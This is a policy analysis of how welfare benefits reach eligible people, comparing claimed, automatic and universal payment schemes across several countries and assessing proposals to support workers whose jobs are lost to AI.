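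The Flemish figures come from Opgroeien, the family policy agency in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Almost 157,000 more pupils received the allowance in the first year of automatic payment. Flanders also raised the amounts and slightly widened the income limits, so automation does not account for the whole increase. Computable, a trade publication, reported that more than 40,000 of the children paid in the first three months came from families who had not known they were entitled.

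The number of children receiving another Flemish supplement, the means-tested social supplement to child benefit, rose by about 320,000 between 2018 and 2023. Opgroeien attributes all of this increase to wider eligibility, though one could easily mistake it for an effect of automation. The largest part, 175,000 children, came from dropping a rule that had limited the supplement to parents with a particular employment or benefit status.

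The French voucher provides a more direct comparison because both methods operated in the same year. Until 2023, officials found eligible households by matching income tax files with housing tax records. This method stopped working when the government abolished the housing tax on main homes. In 2024, the government sent vouchers to the previous year's recipients and asked newly eligible households to apply. Duc and Breuil (2025), in *Les actualités de l’année*, report that officials expected about a million new recipients, but 160,000 used a voucher. The two groups were not identical and the million was an estimate, but these limitations do not easily explain a gap of 66 percentage points in voucher use between the groups.

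Officials then began matching tax data to electricity meters. This identified 3.8 million households in 2025 and 4.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.5 million under the old method, according to the government's reply to Abadie-Amiel, a member of parliament, in *Attribution du chèque énergie et exclusion de certains ménages éligibles*. Abadie-Amiel had pointed out that the new method misses poor tenants whose energy costs are included in their rent, because they have no electricity contract in their own name.

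Even among households that received the voucher automatically, nearly one in five did not use it. Recipients have to activate it online or by post, rather than getting money in their bank account. In *When Eligibility is Not Enough*, Anquetin (2026) used survey data to compare recipients who used their 2022 voucher with those who did not. Households that had received one the year before were about 24 percentage points more likely to use it. This suggests that people learn the procedure, although households with repeated vouchers may also differ in other ways. Paying the money straight into an account would remove the activation step.

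Identifying entitled people from data helps less if they must still apply. Belgium reduces medical charges for people on low incomes, which is a form of health cover rather than cash. People on certain benefits get the reduction automatically, while others must apply and declare their income, according to INAMI, the national health insurance institute. *Improving take up by reaching out to potential beneficiaries* reports a large trial that randomly varied when households identified from linked data were contacted. Contact raised take-up three- to fourfold, but some households still did not respond.

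Canada has gone further with a means-tested cash benefit. Since 2013 the government has automatically enrolled people in its basic old-age pension when tax and other records are complete enough, as they are for about half of new pensioners. Officials then use each year's tax return to check whether these pensioners also qualify for the Guaranteed Income Supplement, a top-up for those on low incomes. Adams gives take-up of 96.8% for the pension and 92.2% for the supplement, whereas only 62% of those entitled to Britain's comparable Pension Credit receive it. The figure for the supplement covers only people who file tax returns, so it excludes some of those most likely to miss out, but this probably does not explain the whole 30-point gap.

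### France fills in the form but keeps the claim

France's *prime d'activité* tops up low wages, and its *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA) provides a minimum income. Gayet's *Non-recours à la prime d'activité* (2026) found that half of eligible households did not receive the wage top-up at the end of 2021. *Non-recours au RSA* (2026) puts the share for the minimum income at over a third.

Recipients of both benefits must declare their income every three months. Since March 2025, the form has arrived with wages, unemployment benefits and pensions already filled in. *Solidarité à la source, un an après* (2026), from Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, reports that 6.4 million recipients now get these forms and that 96% of the declarations in January 2026 went through unchanged.

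People still have to make a first claim and confirm each declaration. Cazain and Chantel (2026) report in *RSA Conjoncture* that about 36,700 households, 12% of all exits, left the RSA in the third quarter of 2025 because their declaration was missing. Some had probably stopped qualifying, but others may have lost money because they did not confirm figures the agency already had.

The first visible effect of the reform was lower spending. Cazain and Chantel say that better data reduce payments by preventing people from under-declaring their income, and an Assemblée nationale committee heard that pre-filling had saved €344 million in 2025. Better data can also help claimants by preventing overpayments, which they normally have to repay. The Sénat reports that officials found 1.8 million non-fraudulent overpayments of the wage top-up in 2024, worth €610 million. It also cites the national audit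 office's view that it is too early to assess the reform. No take-up rate from after the change is available to compare with Gayet's.

The same data can help officials find people who have not claimed. In 2025, Cnaf told nearly 100,000 recipients of housing benefit that they might qualify for the wage top-up. A quarter started a claim within three months, and 10,500 now receive the top-up. Since July 2026, the fund has also pre-filled first claims for people who already get another of its benefits, as Cnaf's *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026) announced. It still requires a claim because it believes people should be free to decline a benefit, and because it lacks reliable data on some kinds of income and on who shares a household.

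### American stimulus cheques and the child tax credit

In 2020 the United States paid most adults up to $1,200 and added $500 for each child under 17. The tax authority, the IRS, already had the incomes and often the bank details of people who had filed returns, so it paid tens of millions of them within weeks. It also used benefit records to pay people on Social Security and some other federal programmes. Most other people had to enter their details on a website.

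The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimated that about 12 million eligible people risked missing out on payments because they did not file tax returns. Around 9 million of them were in households receiving SNAP food assistance or Medicaid health coverage. State agencies therefore had many of their names and addresses, but the IRS had no ready way to pay people from state records.

The 2021 child tax credit had the same weakness. It was worth up to $3,600 a year for a child under six and $3,000 for an older child, and Congress let parents with no earnings receive the full amount. The IRS paid half of it in monthly instalments, the first of which reached about 35 million families. But the Treasury counted roughly 2.3 million children who appeared in health insurance records but not on any recent tax return. Many of their parents earned too little to have to file, so the IRS had the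 most difficulty paying the families who stood to gain most from the new rules.

The government opened a simplified online form for these parents, but it had to persuade them to find and trust the form, and the Californian trials had already shown that messages had little effect on people who do not file tax returns. Automatic payment worked very well for families already in the tax system but left the others with much the same burden as before.

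Agencies can also use records to correct their mistakes. In December 2024, the IRS announced $2.4 billion in automatic payments to about a million people who had filed a 2021 return but had not claimed a later stimulus payment on it. The IRS already had the information it needed to pay them, but used it about three years late.

### What a universal payment still has to check

A universal payment does not require an income test, but officials must still confirm that each recipient exists, lives in the right place and has not already been paid. They also need a way to pay people without a bank account. The three schemes below handle these tasks differently.

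| Scheme | What people have to do | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska's yearly dividend (cash) | Apply every year | More than four in five residents, some of the others being ineligible |
| South Korea's 2025 payments (spending credit) | Apply once in each round | About 99% in the universal round |
| UK Child Benefit (cash) | Claim once for each child | About 97% before 2013, 93% in 2016–17 |

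Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of a fund built from oil revenue. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Applicants must have lived in the state for all of the previous calendar year and intend to stay, and parents apply for their children. Someone who misses the 31 March deadline normally loses that year's money, even if they are clearly a resident. The share of the population paid is not a take-up rate, because recent arrivals and some people with criminal convictions do not qualify.

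South Korea could do more of the checking itself because its national register gives each resident a number. In the first round of payments, which began in July 2025, it offered everyone at least 150,000 won, with more for poorer people and residents of some regions. People applied through their bank card company or at a local office, and staff visited some people who could not travel. Recipients got the money as card credit, which they had to spend by the end of November, mostly at smaller businesses.

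A second round that autumn excluded the richest tenth of the population, and take-up was still about 97.5%. The government used health insurance contributions and property records to work out who qualified, so applicants did not have to prove their income. This suggests that an income limit need not reduce take-up much when the agency checks eligibility itself and excludes only the richest people. The payments were also more heavily publicised and easier to understand than most permanent benefits.

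### The British charge on higher earners

UK Child Benefit was close to a pure universal payment until January 2013, when the government introduced a tax charge on families with a higher earner. The benefit stayed universal on paper, but parents now had to work out whether claiming it was worthwhile. Since April 2024, the charge has been

charge = Child Benefit × (income − £60,000) / £20,000

for incomes between £60,000 and £80,000, and the whole benefit above that. A family with two children received about £2,250 in 2025–26. If the higher earner made £70,000, the charge took back half. The calculation looks at one person's income, so a couple earning £59,000 each keep everything, while a couple with one earner on £80,000 keep nothing.

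For years, most people who owed the charge had to file a tax return, which many employees had never needed to do. Someone could become liable by moving in with a partner who claimed for children from an earlier relationship. People who did not know they owed the charge could face a bill covering several years, sometimes with penalties. The government has since let employees pay it through their wages, but they still have to know that they owe it.

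Parents can avoid the bill by claiming the benefit and declining the money, but many do not claim at all. Take-up fell from about 97% before the charge to around 90% in the early 2020s. Most of the families who stopped claiming were presumably well off. However, a claim for a child under 12 gives a non-working parent credits towards the state pension, even if the family takes no payment. Without a claim, a parent with no earnings of their own could lose part of their future pension because of their partner's salary.

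### Do free meals for everyone remove stigma?

School meals are a useful test of whether universality reduces stigma. Children from poor families often already qualify for free meals, so making meals free for everyone does not change what they pay. If more of these children then eat at school, something other than price must have been stopping them.

New York City began offering free breakfast to all its pupils in 2003. Jacob Leos-Urbel and colleagues found in 2013 that participation rose slightly afterwards, including among pupils who had already been getting breakfast free. In a 2020 study of the city's middle schools, Amy Ellen Schwartz and Michah Rothbart found a larger effect for lunch. When schools made it free for everyone, participation rose by about 11 percentage points among better-off pupils and 5 points among poorer ones.

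Reduced stigma may partly explain the increase among poorer pupils, but universal provision also removes the application form, and some pupils counted as poor may have paid before because their parents had not returned it. Angus Holford found that classmates also affect take-up, using a Scottish trial that made meals free for the youngest pupils. He estimated that, in a typical school, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of classmates eating the meal would reduce non-participation by almost a quarter among children who were already entitled to free meals. These children may have felt less singled out or simply wanted to sit with their friends.

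The results support universality, but a 5-point increase would not close most of the gaps in take-up of cash benefits. Universality may also raise take-up less for cash than for school meals, where it removes a visible difference between pupils. Receiving a bank transfer is less public than eating a free meal, so private shame probably matters more for cash than being seen.

### Cost, and less money for the poorest

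Paying everyone is expensive. With 100 adults, 20 of them poor, and a monthly budget of $6,000, a universal payment gives each person $60. A means-tested payment with full take-up gives each poor person $300. If only 12 of the 20 claim and the agency shares out the same budget, those 12 get $500 each and the other 8 get nothing. The universal payment is better for those 8, but it gives the poor as a group only $1,200 instead of $6,000. A universal payment is therefore not the better way to reduce poverty from a fixed budget, even when take-up of the means-tested payment is quite low.

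Supporters reply that the budget need not be fixed, because taxes can recover the money from people who do not need it. If everyone gets a payment B and pays an extra tax at rate τ on income y,

net gain = B − τ × y

With B at $300 a month and τ at 15%, someone with no income gains $300 and someone earning $1,000 gains $150. Someone earning $2,000 gains nothing, and someone earning $4,000 pays $300 more than they receive. If average income is $2,000, the tax covers the cost. The gross cost of $30,000 for 100 people is therefore much larger than the amount that moves from richer to poorer people.

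A means-tested benefit that starts at $300 and falls by 15 cents for each dollar earned would give the first three people the same amounts. But the means test requires information about poor people before it pays them, while the universal scheme pays first and recovers the money through the tax system. A mistake in the universal scheme is therefore more likely to leave a rich person with too much than a poor person with nothing.

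However, the universal version adds 15% to the tax rate on all earnings, including those far above $2,000, which may discourage some work. Voters may also notice the higher tax more than the payment that offsets it. The British charge shows what can go wrong when a government tries to recover the money through a special calculation instead of an ordinary tax rate.

### Wrong records and government surveillance

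Automatic payments also go to the wrong people when records are out of date. By the end of April 2020, the US government had sent nearly 1.1 million stimulus payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to people who had died. A family asked to repay the money may already have spent it.

Failures to pay eligible people can be larger than payments made in error. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had wrongly sent $1.1 billion of child tax credit instalments to 1.5 million taxpayers, but had failed to send $3.7 billion to 4.1 million who were eligible. Congress protected many lower-income families from having to repay an instalment sent for a child who turned out not to qualify. This kind of protection costs the government money, but it keeps families from owing money because of an agency's mistake.

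Linking records lets the state know more about people's lives. The German bill lets the benefits office retrieve the names and addresses of parents' employers and check some of the parents' other benefits. The government argues that this saves families from repeating what officials already know. But the same links can help an agency stop benefits, and Eurofound's *Europe's digital welfare revolution* (2025) says that European governments have used digital tools far more to find fraud and overpayments than to find people who are missing out on benefits. It also warns that automatic payments may miss homeless people who do not appear in standard databases.

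A universal payment needs less information because it doesn't depend on income, but a residence check can still cut off eligible families. In 2025 the British tax authority stopped Child Benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested that they had left the country permanently. Some had only been on holiday. Families from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could look like emigrants because the records showed no return. The authority apologised and promised to check for signs of current employment in Britain before stopping payments. It could also have asked the families first and kept paying them while it waited for an answer.

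### Needs that differ

A flat payment gives the same amount to someone who is healthy and someone who needs a wheelchair, a special diet or hours of daily care. If it replaced disability benefits, many disabled people would be worse off, however easily it reached them. Most proposals can avoid this by keeping extra payments for extra needs, but they would then also have to keep the assessments that decide who gets them.

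Those assessments are hard to automate. Flanders pays a care supplement for children with a disability or serious illness, and at one time more than 30,000 applications were waiting. Opgroeien reports that, from September 2023, the average time for a case fell from 380 days to about 150. Officials' share of that time dropped from 210 days to 26, but parents still took about 123 days to put together the file. Families receive the universal basic child benefit while they wait, but it does not cover the cost of the care.

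## Income support proposed for an automated economy

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that AI had not yet caused major job displacement and that job cuts linked to it were mostly in technology. The clearest warning sign comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University, who reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not be the cause of this gap. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* objects that such declines began immediately after ChatGPT's release, before companies knew how to make commercial use of it.

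The following proposals to support displaced workers differ most in what a person would have to prove to qualify. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, sets out one scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI and another for everyone. The New York State Assembly's *Transitional Wage Insurance Program* bill (2026) would top up the wages of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wants to widen unemployment insurance (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June with three levels of support, depending on how high unemployment rises. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress, has proposed an "AI dividend" (Axios, *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*).

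| Proposal | What a person would have to show | What they would get |
|---|---|---|
| Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance | AI cost them their job | Longer unemployment benefits, training, and a top-up if their next job pays less |
| New York wage insurance bill | AI or automation cost them their job, and the new one pays less | A top-up of up to $10,000 in total |
| Wyden's unemployment insurance reforms | Past earnings, unemployment and a job search | At least 26 weeks of benefits, and up to 52 when unemployment is high |
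| Anthropic's "basic needs relief" | Their benefits have run out, or they have searched for work without success | Monthly payments once unemployment is around 10% |
| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Nothing about work or income | A small cash payment that can grow |
| Bores's AI dividend | Apparently only that they are American | Direct payments once AI displaces enough workers |

### Proving that trade took the job

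The closest precedent for the first two proposals is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for Americans who lost their jobs to imports. Workers, their union or their employer petitioned the federal government, and in the programme's later form an investigator at the Department of Labor decided whether trade had caused the job losses. If the investigator found that it had, each worker still had to apply separately for income support and training.

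Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes how trade adjustment assistance often failed to reach workers. In the programme's first six years, workers filed 26 petitions and officials approved none. Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and the programme certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied afterwards, possibly because many thought the programme no longer existed. Workers who qualified often waited months or years for help.

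The economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that competition from China cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 130,000 workers a year. At that rate, it would have taken about 15 years to cover 2 million. The comparison is rough, since some of those jobs may have been lost indirectly, such as in shops near a closed factory. Fewer than 50,000 people a year started training, under four in ten of those covered, though some of the others had probably found work.

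Marinescu told empiricrafting in *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers* that a lack of money was to blame. Congress capped the budget, so the programme could not grow with the damage. The cap must have mattered, but it does not explain why officials rejected every early petition. Equitable Growth puts more weight on officials' efforts to keep the wrong workers out, and the early rejections and the collapse in approvals after 1980 support that view.

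Workers who got the help did fairly well, according to the best recent research. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. He could do this because some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, which also means that getting help depended partly on luck. Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during the course but earned $50,000 more over ten years. An official evaluation from 2012 had found a net loss to society of almost $54,000 per participant, but it followed people for only four years, which included the Great Recession.

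New approvals stopped in 2022, when Congress let the programme lapse.

### Proving that AI took the job

Nobody records each task that a company hands to software the way customs officers record imports. Marinescu suggests that officials attribute a layoff to AI if the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and the employer has recently invested in it. She expects this test to miss some layoffs caused by AI and to wrongly count others, and she says she has not fully worked out the process.

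Some mistakes about who lost a job to AI would be unavoidable. An accounting firm with ten bookkeepers might buy software that does the work of two of them, lose a client who accounted for another two jobs in the same month, and lay off four people. AI cost two of them their jobs, but there may be no fact about which two. All four would sensibly qualify for payments under Marinescu's test. Bookkeepers at a neighbouring firm would not qualify if their firm bought no AI and closed because a competitor's software let it halve its prices. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had a similar gap until 2002, when Congress extended it to people who made components for products hit by imports.

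The test would also leave out people whom AI kept from being hired. If the Stanford researchers are right about young workers, many of those harmed cannot show that they lost a job.

New York's bill would bar officials from refusing a claim solely because the employer would not provide documents. They could accept the worker's own testimony or labour market data. But the worker must have qualified for unemployment insurance and must apply within 60 days of starting the new job, so someone who learns of the scheme after that would get nothing.

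The weekly payment would equal the full difference between the old wage and the new one, for up to 104 weeks or until the payments totaled $10,000. A bookkeeper whose pay fell from $1,200 a week to $900 would reach the cap after 33 weeks. Only someone whose pay had fallen by $96 a week or less could receive payments for the full two years.

Wage insurance has a promising record. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered a version to workers over 50, and Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below that age. They found that the insurance raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17% over two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four years. They concluded that it paid for itself. Anthropic, which also recommends wage insurance, notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

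Equitable Growth would remove much of the need to prove that AI caused a job loss by naming high-risk occupations in advance and treating anyone who loses a job in one as eligible. Togo's emergency programme similarly selected people by the occupation they had already declared. Marinescu worries that occupation alone may be too crude, though the inclusion errors would be mild because everyone paid by mistake would still have lost a job. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) offers a costed plan to protect workers from AI disruption. Any such insurance will need a similar eligibility rule if it covers only losses caused by AI.

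People also disagree about whether support should depend on the cause of a job loss at all. Marinescu argues that society has chosen to let AI spread quickly and so owes something to the people it hurts. There may also be a political reason to compensate them. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in 2004 the governing party lost more votes from job losses to foreign competition where officials had denied more workers Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

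The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. Equitable Growth points out that it would be odd to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off in an ordinary downturn. That objection seems hard to answer, because both have the same need to pay rent. It is a reason not to make basic support depend on why someone lost their job, but a weaker reason to oppose extra retraining help for people whose whole occupation is shrinking.

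### Unemployment insurance before and during 2020

Unemployment insurance doesn't require proof that a particular technology caused a layoff. Claimants usually have to show that they earned enough before becoming unemployed, did not quit without good reason, and are looking for work. The Argument prefers unemployment insurance to anything new mainly because it already exists in every state.

In 2019, about 28% of unemployed Americans received regular state unemployment benefits, with rates ranging from around a tenth in North Carolina to more than half in New Jersey. These rates measure coverage rather than take-up, because they count many people who had quit, had never worked or had used up their benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites an official finding from 2022 that almost 75% of "potentially eligible" unemployed people had not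 applied. States would have refused some of them, so non-take-up was presumably lower. Still, confusion about the rules and a complicated application put off people who did qualify.

At the start of the pandemic in March 2020, new claims rose within two weeks from around 200,000 a week to more than 6 million. Many states' old computer systems could not handle the volume, and some people waited months for their first payment. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because those systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's wages. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work.

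Congress also created a separate benefit for gig workers and the self-employed, whom the regular system excluded, and states had to build it from scratch. To get the money out, they at first let people declare their own past earnings, which also made it easy for criminals to claim with stolen identities. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in all the pandemic unemployment programmes totalled between $100 billion and $135 billion. States were therefore making both kinds of error at once, on a huge scale.

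Some of this came from having to invent rules in an emergency. A permanent benefit for the self-employed would give states time to collect their earnings records before the next surge. But it would not help if the records were still missing when the surge came. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reported in May 2026 that efforts to upgrade the system had gained little momentum in Congress.

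### What Wyden's bill would change

The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), Wyden's bill, would set national minimums. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly amount would be at least

0.75 × earnings in the best quarter / 13

unless this exceeded the state's maximum, which could be no lower than two-thirds of its average weekly wage. A worker who earned $13,000 in her best quarter would get $750 a week. In a state with an average wage of $1,200, the maximum would be at least $800, so she would get the full $750.

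States often leave the latest completed quarter out of the earnings they count, which can disqualify someone who started work recently. The bill would also make states count that quarter for people who would otherwise fail the earnings test. Because wage files arrive late, some of these people may have to send in payslips, so the change would exclude fewer people but add a little paperwork.

A new jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the regular system, including gig workers. An earlier version, summarised by Senator Bennet (2025), also covered people looking for their first job, which would help young people.

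According to Blake, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. Because the trigger would be automatic, recipients would not have to wait for Congress to pass an emergency extension, and the state could keep paying people whose claims it had already approved. The trigger would not help people who never made a claim. Most of the bill's provisions cover who qualifies, how much they get and for how long. These are easier to set by law than the quality of service, such as whether claimants can get through by phone.

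The bill also includes Transition Wages for workers who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. Blake reports up to 26 extra weeks of support and cites a Roll Call article that puts the possible total at two years. If claimants had to prove that AI caused their job loss, Transition Wages would bring TAA's main problem into unemployment insurance.

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes recent bills, many centred on training. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax the AI industry to pay for training and a stronger safety net. The *AI Disruption Plan* from the think tank Third Way proposes a national minimum unemployment benefit, automatic triggers and federal wage insurance. Blake thought in October that Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Senate. They lose that control in January,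 though President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Anthropic's tiers and the documented search

Anthropic's framework links support to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic favours measures such as wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for every American, though it acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and add "basic needs relief", a monthly payment for displaced workers whose benefits have run out and for new entrants who can't find work. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the payments would reach more people and gradually move towards the same amount for all recipients instead of depending on past wages.

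However, a person's need does not depend on the national unemployment rate. Someone who exhausts 26 weeks of benefits when unemployment is 5% is as short of money as someone who does so at 10%, but would not get basic needs relief. Anthropic also recommends tracking labor force participation, wages and underemployment. This might reveal a problem that is not visible in the unemployment rate, but it would not help someone who cannot find work when the economy is strong.

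New entrants would have to complete "some period of documented search" before they were paid. This condition would begin to matter at 10% unemployment, when a search is least likely to lead to a job. As with Medicaid's work rule, people could do what was required and still be denied benefits because they could not document it.

Marinescu's research gives a reason to relax the job-search requirement as unemployment rises. Generous benefits may lead people to send fewer applications, but when applicants far outnumber vacancies, this has little effect on how many people get hired, because the applications mostly compete for the same jobs. Help with job search also stops working when too many people in the same market receive it. An automatic trigger could therefore suspend the requirement at the same unemployment rate that extends the benefit.

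Anthropic wants states to replace the systems that were overwhelmed in 2020 with ones that process claims faster, adapt quickly when the rules change and check identities across state lines. These improvements would have prevented some of the worst delivery failures of the pandemic. Anthropic's framework does not discuss how to reach eligible people who never apply, although the data links used for identity checks could help find them.

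### Payments without a test

Marinescu's Digital Dividend would place a small sales tax on digital companies, invest the revenue in a fund and pay the returns to everyone in cash. It would start very small and grow if AI permanently destroyed many jobs. She wants to start early because people may be more willing to share the gains before they know who the winners are.

A fund takes a long time to grow large enough to pay a large dividend. If it earned 4% a year and paid out all of its earnings, a dividend of $20 a month would require $6,000 of investments for each adult, and $1,000 a month would require $300,000. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would therefore take a fund of $81 trillion, more than twice the country's yearly output. Anything close to a living income would have to come mostly from current taxes.

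Andrey Fradkin, one of Marinescu's interviewers, worried that jobs might disappear well before the economy could afford such a payment. He imagined AI adding half a percentage point a year to growth. After five years, output would be about 2.5% higher than otherwise, or roughly $3,000 per American adult, while a payment of $1,000 a month would cost $12,000 a year. Marinescu replied that people who expect mass unemployment usually also expect much faster growth. That is a fair answer to technologists who predict both, but governments could face mass unemployment without much faster growth.

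In April 2026, Bores proposed direct payments that would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". A tax on AI use, public stakes in leading AI companies and changes to the tax code would pay for them. His proposed dividend is unrelated to a non-profit pilot of the same name, which Moneywise describes as combining cash for affected workers with retraining.

Bores's trigger still depends on proof that AI caused job losses, but the government has to provide it instead of the claimant. This is better because economists can estimate how many drivers would have had jobs without self-driving cars, but not which ones. However, a dispute over the estimate could delay everyone's money. A trigger based on total employment would avoid that dispute.

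OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has shown interest in a universal basic income, according to The Argument, and Elon Musk talks of a "universal high income". The Argument contends that even a universal programme needs eligibility rules and new systems to deliver it. One of its readers responded that if AI left no jobs to apply for, unemployment insurance would have to drop its job-search requirement and its time limit. Excluding students who had never found a first job would then be unfair, the reader argued, and removing the work history requirement as well would leave a basic income.

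The reader's argument holds only if nearly all jobs disappear. While many jobs remain, conditions on unemployment insurance can still direct money to people who have lost their earnings. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* also rejects basic income as the goal of policy and proposes economic dignity instead.

### The designs compared

In this illustration, 200,000 of 1,000,000 adults are in need, and the payment is $1,000 a month. A means-tested benefit that people must claim reaches 60% of those in need. Under automatic payment, the agency identifies 85% of those in need from records and pays 95% of the people it identifies. Both schemes wrongly pay 3% of the other 800,000 adults. A universal payment reaches 97% of all adults.

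| | Claimed | Automatic | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in need who are paid | 120,000 | 161,500 | 194,000 |
| People in need who are missed | 80,000 | 38,500 | 6,000 |
| Other people paid | 24,000 | 24,000 | 776,000 |
| Monthly cost | $144m | $185.5m | $970m, or $194m if taxes recover everything paid to the rest |

The claimed benefit costs the least overall, partly because it misses so many people. It costs $1,200 for each person in need who is paid, while the automatic benefit costs $1,149. The universal payment costs $5,000 before taxes and $1,000 with full recovery. Richer people could pay back more than $1,000, while those just above the line pay back less.

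The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Take-up of the claimed benefit rises to 88%, as in SNAP | It misses 24,000 and costs $200m |
| Two-fifths of those the records would have identified lost their income too recently to show up | Automatic payment misses 103,100 and costs $120.9m |
| Inclusion errors double to 6% | The claimed benefit costs $168m and the automatic one $209.5m |
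| Everyone the universal payment misses is in need | It misses 30,000 |
| Taxes recover only 80% of what the rest receive | The universal payment costs $349.2m |

The universal payment misses the fewest people in the base case, and only a very good claims process would miss fewer than it does in its worst case. Automatic payment comes second, ahead of a claimed benefit with 60% take-up, if the records identify at least 63% of those in need. An agency working from last year's tax returns could easily fall below 63% after a wave of layoffs, so it would also need monthly payroll data or a good application process.

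The cost ranking depends on how much of the universal payment taxes recover. This assumption can change the payment's net cost by $776 million a month, far more than any other in the table. If taxes recover more than about 96% of what people who are not in need receive, the universal payment is the cheapest way to support each person in need. As recovery falls further below that level, it soon becomes the most expensive.

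A scheme only for people who lose their jobs to AI would reach fewer of the people in need than any of the three. Suppose half of the 200,000 people in need had lost their jobs to AI, 60% of that half applied, and officials accepted 70% of the applications. The scheme would pay 42,000 people and miss 158,000, including 100,000 it was not meant to cover because they had not lost their jobs to AI.

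If automation raised the number of people in need from 200,000 to 500,000, the claimed benefit would miss 200,000 of them and the universal payment would miss 15,000. The universal payment's gross cost would stay at $970 million, but fewer people would finance it. Besides giving back their own payments, those not in need would have to contribute an average of $970 a month each, up from about $243.

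Few workers could afford that, so much of the money would have to come from companies and their owners. Anthropic warns that the American tax system taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, so revenue would fall behind as AI shifted income from workers to owners. It lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as possible replacements. Marinescu's interviewers doubted that a digital sales tax would raise much if customers could hide their location with a VPN, and she agreed that its designers would have to plan for avoidance from the start.
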